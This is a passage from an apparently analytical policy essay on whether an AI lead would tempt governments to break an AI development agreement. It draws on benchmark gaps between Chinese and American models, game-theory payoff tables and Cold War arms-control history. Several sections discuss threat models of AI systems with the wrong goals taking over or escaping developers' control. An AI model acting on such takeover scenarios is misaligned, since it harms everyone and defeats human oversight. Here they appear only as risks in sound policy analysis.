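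Defenders were also unusually well prepared. The American standards agency, NIST, already had replacements designed to resist quantum computers, based on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving sooner. Even with a warning and a finished replacement, two of the world's most capable technology companies need months to switch. Many organizations will probably take longer, and there may be no replacement ready for the next weakness AI finds.

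The people who made the discovery issued the warning themselves. A government that had broken an agreement to gain an advantage would have kept quiet, and its rivals would have continued on the slower schedule. It could also have kept some of the benefit after they switched to new encryption, which doesn't protect messages already copied. In its notice, the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

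Finding a flaw in the mathematics of encryption would be very valuable to an intelligence service for several years, which may be enough to tempt a government to cheat on an agreement. But it would not locate a submarine or stop a missile, and it would not expose messages encoded with a printed table of random codes.

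## Why do others expect rivals to catch up?

People who expect an AI lead to be worth little usually rely on at least one of three claims. The first is that rivals can copy a leader's AI quickly, so a lead doesn't last. The second is that the gains go to the country that uses AI most widely, and if adoption is slow, the leader can't do much with its lead while it has one. The third is that progress depends on chips, data and experiments that better software cannot replace, so a three-month lead remains worth about three months of ordinary progress.

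Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Paul Christiano, who used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, thinks AI progress and copying could both be very fast. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could arrive within a year. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, he also warns that China could steal the superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

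### Ding on how technologies change the balance of power

The claim about adoption has the most historical support. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why industrial revolutions have changed which country is strongest. His explanation centers on *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. Those industries have to reorganize before they benefit much, which takes decades, so being first brings little lasting advantage. The country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology furthest through its economy, which requires many competent engineers more than a few brilliant scientists. Ding gives this explanation more weight than the common one, that a country rises by entering a new, fast-growing industry first and keeping most of the profits.

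One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914, when it became the leading industrial economy. Germany also looked like a strong candidate to overtake Britain. Its universities led the world in chemistry, and its companies came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes, a new industry that depended heavily on science. Ding argues that machine tools, a less glamorous technology, mattered more. These tools cut metal parts so precisely that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. American armories had developed many of them to make guns, and manufacturers then used much the same tools to make sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

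The technology was no secret. British engineers had built many of the early machine tools, and the British government bought American gun-making machinery in the 1850s. Rivals had decades to copy the American system but still adopted it less widely. Ding attributes this largely to American technical education, which gave many mechanical engineers practical training, and to common standards for parts such as screws.

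Faster adoption can outweigh a head start. Suppose one country gets a technology six months before its rival but needs 20 years to adopt it fully, while the rival needs 15, and both adopt it at a steady rate. Two years after the first country starts, each is a tenth of the way to full adoption, and from then on the rival is ahead. A government that expects AI to work like this has little reason to break an agreement for a six-month lead. It could also go on adopting the models it already has under an agreement that halts the training of more capable ones.

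Ding's theory applies less well to the first months after AI research becomes automated. It explains how countries rise over decades, but a government tempted to cheat may be thinking of a military advantage within a year or two. The theory also assumes that skilled people are scarce, but an AI system that could do a mechanical engineer's work would itself supply some of the skills needed to adopt it.

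### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they think people should see it as a tool rather than as something like a separate species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, and they expect the economic effects to take decades. One of their precedents is the electric motor. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with a large motor gained little. The big gains came only after they redesigned their factories and retrained their workers, which took about forty years.

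Their position in late 2026 leaves more room for rapid progress in AI itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect human and organizational change to determine how fast society changes. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle and with people who want to protect existing institutions from AI.

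Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They start from this delay and ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. The delay is therefore partly a choice. A government that believed it was in a decisive race could waive some of its own rules, although factories would still take time to build.

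Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. These findings are decent evidence about 2026 but weaker evidence about how long the gap will last. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

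RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) turns the claim about adoption into advice for the American government. It criticizes the view, common in national security circles, that the United States and China are in a sprint which one of them will win within a few years by introducing AGI. It recommends preparing instead for an "AI diffusion marathon" and sets out a national strategy for spreading AI. This marathon view is compatible with Abraham and colleagues' model, also published by RAND, which has a first and a second place. In that model, the marathon view means that second place is worth nearly as much as first.

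### Whether the race has a finish line

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that AI development is continuous and that no single threshold would make a country all-powerful. Graylin also argues that competitors would replicate AGI, much as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. Among users of the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025.

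Graylin also points out that armed forces need models they have tested, certified and built into their operations. In the United States, accrediting a model for national security work can take more than 12 months. Planners of recent American operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. If a military's models are that far behind those in its own country's laboratories, a rival's lead of a few months may make little difference on the battlefield.

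However, even if no lead in AI is final, one side could still gain a great deal by getting far ahead. The nuclear precedent also offers limited reassurance, because the United States' four-year monopoly gave it little time to exploit a small stock of bombs, but four years would be a very long lead if AI did decades of research in each one.

As one piece of evidence that AI advantages are temporary, Graylin says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equals Anthropic's Mythos model in cyber capability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), partly supports this. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Both companies are American, so the comparison is weak evidence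 of how quickly China catches up.

### Erdil's doubts about a software explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues from limits outside software. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a November discussion, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which the software feedback loop alone fits perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years.

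Patel's introduction puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo's is above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil expects substantial progress before then, including, in 2027, AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

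According to Patel, the two agree that their probabilities are not hugely different and that either one justifies a serious plan. But the difference has quite a large effect on the penalty a treaty needs. Take the earlier compliance condition, with a gain of 100, an 80% chance of punishment and no added risk of catastrophe. Suppose cheating wins an unpunishable lead only if there is an intelligence explosion. With a 20% chance of an explosion, a penalty of about 31 is enough to deter cheating. With a 50% chance, the penalty must be 125, which is more than the gain from cheating.

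### How far behind Chinese models are

The claim about copying is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare Chinese and American models on the same tests. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese developers took an average of seven months to match an American model's score on the Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. This figure compares open and closed models rather than countries, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

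CAISI estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard they are, then finds the American model closest in ability. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with a model eight months older and, according to The Decoder, thought the gap was widening. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, implies a gap of about six months overall and four months in cyber capability. More recently, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a similar cyber gap.

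| Source and subject | Chinese model | American model of similar ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | o4-mini, April 2025 | 7 months |
| The Decoder on CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
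| AISI, cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

Graylin gives a much smaller gap of two to three months but does not explain how it was measured. He adds that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones. Stanford's AI Index made a similar comparison and described the gap as "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026).

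A small difference in test scores can hide a long lag between models. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, weaker models can score almost as well without being nearly as capable. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the measured gap depends on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
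| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

China appears to have caught up in the first two rows but not in the last, which comes from a test that CAISI wrote and did not publish, so no developer could have trained on the questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did much worse on CAISI's private test than that ranking implies.

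But CAISI's overall estimate may already be out of date. A week after it appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in one ranking of front-end coding and cast doubt on estimates of a six- to 12-month gap, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). A gap of two to three months is therefore possible on some tests, especially just after a Chinese release, but the more careful measurements mostly give four to eight months.

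### How followers catch up

Published research is the most open way for knowledge to reach rivals. Graylin notes that Chinese developers usually release detailed technical papers with their major models, and that more than 40% of the world's AI papers come from researchers in China. Open weights save a follower even more work, because it can start from the finished model. For example, the American company Cursor announced its own advanced coding model, which turned out to be a modified version of Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

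A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called *distillation*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Graylin doubts this because about half the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, and adds that most laboratories distil from one another. Both could be partly right, since excellent researchers can still save months by copying. But a developer that depends on distillation has to wait until it can query the better model.

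A rival that steals the leader's models avoids this wait. Theft would also make it harder for the leader to slow down if its own models began to behave dangerously, because its rival would have the same system. According to Patel's summary, Christiano proposes that laboratories pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

Once AI does most of the research, a leading laboratory could close several of these channels at once. It could stop publishing and keep its best models for internal use. Its automated researchers would not take jobs with competitors or discuss their work at conferences. Suppose a laboratory now releases each model two months after finishing it, and a follower matches it five months after release. Public tests show a gap of five months, but the real gap is seven. If the laboratory kept each model to itself for a year, a follower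 that relied on distillation would be 17 months behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI already use models they haven't released, including the ones that found the cryptographic weaknesses. But keeping the best models private for long would be expensive, because companies pay for chips partly by selling access to their models. Davidson described the same problem with blocking exports. A government that had decided to break an agreement might be more willing than a company to bear the cost.

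A shortage of computing power could also hold followers back. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an August interview, discusses how Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. A rival that stole their models would then have far fewer chips to run them on. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could already leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

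### What today's gap says about the gap after research speeds up

A follower can get closer to the leader in time while falling further behind in capability. AISI estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and four to seven months behind by July 2026. The midpoint of the estimates fell from 8 months to 5.5. But if the pace of progress had doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic, 5.5 months would bring as much improvement as 11 months did before, and the gap in capability would have grown.

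On these figures, the capability gap has shrunk only if progress sped up by less than about 45%, and METR's plausible range includes values above and below that. The comparison is rough because METR studied one company's models in general and AISI studied cyber tasks. Still, it means the shrinking delay is weak evidence that followers could keep up with a much faster leader.

The problem becomes much worse if research accelerates as sharply as some people now expect. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicts that automating AI research will compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. If one year brought ten years of progress, a six-month delay would equal five years of progress at today's pace. The follower would have to cut its delay to about 18 days to keep the capability gap from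 growing. A spy might copy a model that quickly, but a developer that had to work out the methods for itself, with fewer chips, probably could not catch up in that time.

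## Does the danger of losing control of AI, or of war, cancel the prize?

The first state to automate AI research may gain a decisive lead if the research then accelerates too sharply for others to catch up. Several writers argue that a state should not race even then, because whatever makes a lead decisive also makes it very dangerous to pursue. If they are right, states have the strongest reasons to keep an agreement when the lead they could gain by breaking it is most decisive.

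### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that they attribute to advocates of racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require very rapid progress and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are fairly rational, care most about survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to bring three dangers.

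The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy once the project is finished has a reason to attack the leader's data centers and chip factories before then. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The leader could escape this danger if its rival didn't understand the stakes, but then the leader would have no reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work because the project would need so many chips and so much power. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety.

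The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every other military could presumably defeat its developer's military too. The rapid progress that makes a lead decisive also leaves little time to learn to control each new system, and methods that worked on earlier systems may fail.

The third danger is to the winner's own institutions. The few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, including its courts and its army. An American project meant to protect democracy from China might therefore end it in the United States.

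Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, describe these dangers as three barriers that a state has to get past in turn. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each (an invented figure), it would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all three.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, has the last two numbers reversed, which would make restraint better whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should keep an agreement if it sees even a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

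Fudenberg and Koh find something similar when they let each firm hide its newest models for a fixed period. If the danger is moderate, restraint can last only when that period is short. If the danger is high enough, restraint can last no matter how long the firms can hide their work, although a race is also possible. But both firms in this model know how great the danger is.

### How much work the risks do

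In Katzke and Futerman's example, the payoff for mutual restraint is 10, five times what a lone racer gets, so they assume most of what the example is meant to show. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build up their payoffs in stages, which makes it easier to see how much depends on the risks.

They argue that racing is against the interest even of the likely winner, and they list five ways in which it could end in catastrophe:

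- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- A small group uses an obedient system to seize power.
- A rival starts a preventive war.
- Rapid changes disrupt one part of society after another until the damage is beyond repair.
- People gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

Learning how to make AI do what its developers intend would prevent only one of these catastrophes, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. The others could still happen, some long after a state had won the race.

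Racing also makes safety research harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. And testing for dangerous abilities is of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop when a system fails a test.

The table shows their payoffs, starting with the view they criticize and ending with their own. The last column, calculated from those payoffs, shows how likely a state must think its rival is to hold back before the state should hold back too.

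| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | no amount is enough |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | no amount is enough |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. But the order of the payoffs is enough to show that, even with the risks counted, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Counting the risks makes a mutual race worse, but it doesn't make racing alone less tempting. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, where they also lower the prize and raise the value of cooperation.

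Their argument may be stronger than they think. A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI. Suppose that, as in RAND's model, the danger lowers both states' payoffs by the same amount whenever either one races. If we subtract 2 from every payoff in the first row except mutual restraint, a state should hold back once it is two-thirds confident that its rival will too. If we subtract 4, it needs to be only 40% confident. A large enough shared danger can therefore produce a trust dilemma even if a lead really is decisive.

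Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

### Danger for everyone and danger for the careless

The danger discussed so far is *unconditional*, meaning that it applies to whichever state builds superintelligence first, however careful that state is. A *conditional* danger applies only to a careless state. A government that believes the danger is conditional can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still want to build it first, because it expects to be careful.

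The next example also uses invented numbers. A state assigns a value of 100 to winning safely, 50 to a world in which nobody crosses, 0 to losing to a rival that keeps control, and −100 to a catastrophe. A state that reneges is certain to cross first.

| Danger of catastrophe | Value of crossing first | Value if the rival crosses first | Prize | Trust needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
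| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | no amount is enough |
| 40% whoever crosses, and it harms both | 20 | −40 | 60 | 67% |
| 40% whoever crosses, and it harms only that state | 20 | 20 | 0 | none |
| 5% for this state and 40% for its rival, and it harms both | 90 | −40 | 130 | no amount is enough |

The conditional danger in the last row makes the prize *larger* than it would be with no danger, because the state loses little of the value of winning and has an extra reason to fear its careless rival. Warnings about loss of control could therefore encourage a government to break an agreement if it trusts its own engineers much more than its rival's.

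The unconditional danger in the second row has the opposite effect, although it leaves some of the prize. The state would still much rather cross first than let its rival do so, but it would prefer that nobody cross, so it no longer wants to cheat a rival that keeps the agreement. Its only remaining reason to cheat is fear that the rival will, and inspections can reduce that fear.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares this kind of danger to several cities each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, hurrying to get the treasure before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace argues that people can race even when racing is not in their interest. The comparison is a good argument against racing to win, but it makes restraint look safer than it is. Soldiers hidden in a horse attack the city that let them in, as in the third row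 of the table, where the prize disappears. An AI system that escaped control could also harm countries that had stayed out of the race.

### Why the most dangerous partner is a government that doubts the danger

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the danger of losing control doesn't deter a country from building superintelligence. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, so building it carries a 10% risk to human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. The United States builds because 10% is the smaller risk.

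An agreement could solve this problem by lowering the 20% to below 10%. But if Washington put the danger at only 1%, inspectors would have to reduce its doubt about China to below 1%. A government that wanted to win as well as survive would be even harder to satisfy.

The government most likely to break an agreement is therefore one that believes an AI lead would be decisive but doubts the danger of war or of losing control of AI. It expects a large gain at little risk, and has strong reason to fear that its rival will take the lead first. A government that doubts both the decisiveness and the danger has less to gain from breaking the agreement, and one that believes in both has a reason to comply if it trusts its rival to do the same.

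*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) connects this problem to the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors each judge for themselves whether a risk is worth taking, the least cautious one decides for all of them. If five states could build superintelligence and each had an independent 10% chance of judging it safe enough, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 41%.

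A government may also accept that the danger is real but think it could manage it better than its rival. Aschenbrenner argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could use some of its extra time for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use the time that way. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. Katzke and Futerman's account of war also implies that a lead long enough for careful work is long enough to convince the rival that it will lose, which is when it has most reason to attack.

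Seeing a danger also does not guarantee that people will act on it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback. Appetite for risk alone did not explain these choices, and fear of falling behind, early habits and responses to the opponent also mattered. Governments have more time and advice than the participants did, but they have at least as much reason to fear falling behind.

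### Who would pay for a mistake

Readers of *The Manhattan Trap* have objected that it treats a state's interest and its citizens' interest as the same. Mutual restraint might be best for the people of both countries even if each government still preferred to race alone.

This objection is strongest against the third danger, the concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman count it as a harm to the state that wins, but the people who would hold that power may be the ones deciding whether to build the system. For them it could be part of the prize. The objection is weaker against loss of control and nuclear war, which would probably harm leaders too. Even then, a leader might expect to get credit for winning before the next election and to face the danger some years later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such domestic contests, and give the four-year American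 presidential cycle as an example.

Another objection is that a government may want superintelligence mainly for its economy. It might expect AI to multiply national output tenfold but never to defeat an army. Losing control of that system could still be disastrous, but the government's own beliefs would no longer imply that the system could overpower the state. Rivals would also have less reason to attack.

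### War as a cost of racing

War differs from loss of control in a way that matters a great deal for an agreement, because a government can believe its engineers are careful enough to keep control of a system, but their care can't prevent an attack. The confident government in the last row of the earlier table values crossing first at 90. If an attack would stop the project and leave the country at −100, a 21% chance of attack is enough to make that government prefer a world in which nobody crosses.

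Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the program, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point in AI's progress at which to attack.

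An agreement would partly supply that missing point, since training past the agreed limit, unlike ordinary progress, is a clear violation. Rendall and colleagues, who note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, also think war would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. That could happen soon after the research-automation trigger, so the danger of war could be greatest at about the time when cheating is most tempting.

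But the risk of war depends on what the rival believes and knows. A violator has little reason to fear an attack if it expects its rival to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or if it thinks it can hide its work until the end. Fear of war therefore deters open breaches more than secret ones.

### What happens as AI becomes safer

No state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues expect governments to have good reason to share what they learn about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

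Shared safety research would make everyone better off if superintelligence arrived anyway, but it would also remove some of the danger that keeps states from building it. If research cut the risk in the second row of the earlier table from 40% to 5% for both states, the value of crossing first would rise from 20 to 90, and the prize from 60 to 95. A state that was content to keep the agreement with a rival it trusted would now prefer to break it.

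Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite result. In their model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. The firms move forward as fast as safety allows rather than stopping altogether, so faster safety research means that a firm gives up less by holding back. An agreement whose limit stayed the same as AI became safer would lose that advantage.

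## What happened in earlier arms agreements when cheating promised a large advantage?

Between 1922 and 1972, states negotiated over battleships, atomic bombs, nuclear tests and germ weapons. If the compliance condition is roughly right, they should have kept the limits that gave a cheater little advantage or left its rivals time to respond. They mostly did, but the Soviet biological weapons programme and Japan's departure from the naval treaties are harder to explain.

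### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. This would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant the authority did not run would itself be a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

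Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that punishment had to be swift because a country that seized a plant from the international atomic authority might need only 12 months to build a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years.

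Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. The Baruch Plan would have required him to stop, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were in place. His foreign minister, Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote gave Moscow an idea of who would judge violations if there were no veto. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either.

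Nobody signed the plan, so it is not evidence about compliance, but it does suggest that a large prize can prevent an agreement and that a severe penalty may not help if one side expects to be the one punished. The timing was also bad, because one country already had the bomb and the other was racing to get it. Governments that negotiate before anyone has automated AI research will know less about who will be ahead, which may make it easier for them to agree.

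### Four years as the only nuclear power

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Two of the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had expected a lead of no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to take several years longer than it did.

The American atomic monopoly did not prove decisive, and American planners did not expect it to. As Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, a military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that followed assumed that Soviet armies would still overrun much of Western Europe and that the Western allies would have to fight their way back, as they had in 1944.

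The bomb did not give the United States much diplomatic leverage either. Stalin feared that Washington would use it to extract concessions, so he made a point of refusing them. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman sent bombers to Europe as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Holloway thinks that the monopoly made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, and that it gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe.

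The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is good evidence that a state can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still not dominate its rivals. It is weaker evidence about AI. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and had to manufacture each one, whereas a state with enough chips can run many copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one. Truman also never tried to use the monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union by force, so nobody knows what a more ruthless government could have achieved.

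### How many inspections were enough?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium lasted nearly three years. In March 1961 an American panel found no intelligence to support the idea that the Soviet Union had tested in secret. That August, Moscow announced that it was resuming tests. A Soviet negotiator later explained that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that the Soviet Union could not let it keep this advantage, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

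The main penalty for the Soviet Union was that the United States resumed testing too. Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks but did not resume tests in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. An open breach can therefore give the violator a head start if it has prepared and its rival has not. A state could do the same with AI by assembling chips and planning experiments during a pause, then leaving the agreement without warning.

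The negotiators also had to decide how to catch secret tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the suspicious sites. It first asked for about 20 inspections a year, a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. By February 1963 it was asking for seven, while the Soviet Union offered two or three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

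The table shows how much difference this would have made to a cheater. It assumes that there are 100 unidentified events a year, including the secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test when they visit one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of 5 secret tests | Chance of catching at least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 7 | 31% | 53% |
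| 20 | 68% | 90% |

Seven inspections would have been about twice as likely as three to catch a cheater. Whether either number was enough depended on what a cheater could gain. Fisk reported in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that the 1961 panel thought the Soviet Union might hide explosions of up to 50 kilotons in huge underground cavities that muffled the shock. Hiding tests this way would make them three to five times as expensive and delay them by two to five years. If the Soviet Union cheated as much as it could while the United States complied, its ability to attack American nuclear forces would eventually improve, but the panel did not agree on how much this would matter.

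In the nuclear test ban talks, cheating offered an uncertain gain after several years, but the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In August 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each could detect the others' tests from a distance. They stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued underground, so they had little reason to cheat.

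### When a violation is militarily significant

Some American officials accepted from the start that no inspection system would catch everything. In 1959 the acting secretary of state reported that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin developed this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), arguing that inspectors need not find every violation, as long as they find any dangerous one in time for the other side to respond.

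The standard became whether inspectors would detect a *militarily significant* violation early enough for the rival to respond. Suppose a state needs four years to secretly build enough missiles to threaten its rival. If inspectors would find the missiles within two years and the rival needs one year to respond, the treaty is safe even though the state can cheat undetected for up to two years. A similar argument for a complete test ban appeared in the Congressional Record in 1973. Seismometers could by then identify explosions of more than a few kilotons, and smaller secret tests seemed unlikely to matter much because strategic weapons were ten times as powerful.

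The standard became controversial in the 1980s. American satellites had found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Reagan administration treated it as a serious breach that might support a nationwide missile defence. Critics replied that a single radar changed little. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, thought that quibbling over technicalities distracted from the state of American forces after two decades of arms control. In 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the administration's negotiator Paul Nitze defended it by much the same standard, arguing that the United States could detect a significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit.

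The standard seems sensible, but it leaves much unresolved for AI, because two governments that disagree about how sharply AI research is accelerating will also disagree about whether three months of secret training is a significant violation.

### What happens after detection

Detecting violations does not deter them if no response follows. Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, made this point in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He had already set out the basic idea of the compliance condition in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*.

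Iklé doubted that world opinion would hurt a violator much, because people forget quickly. He thought the injured government might also hold back to protect other policies it cared about more. Even a military response might not be enough if it only restored the balance that would have existed without the treaty, because the violator could gain by cheating undetected and would lose nothing if caught.

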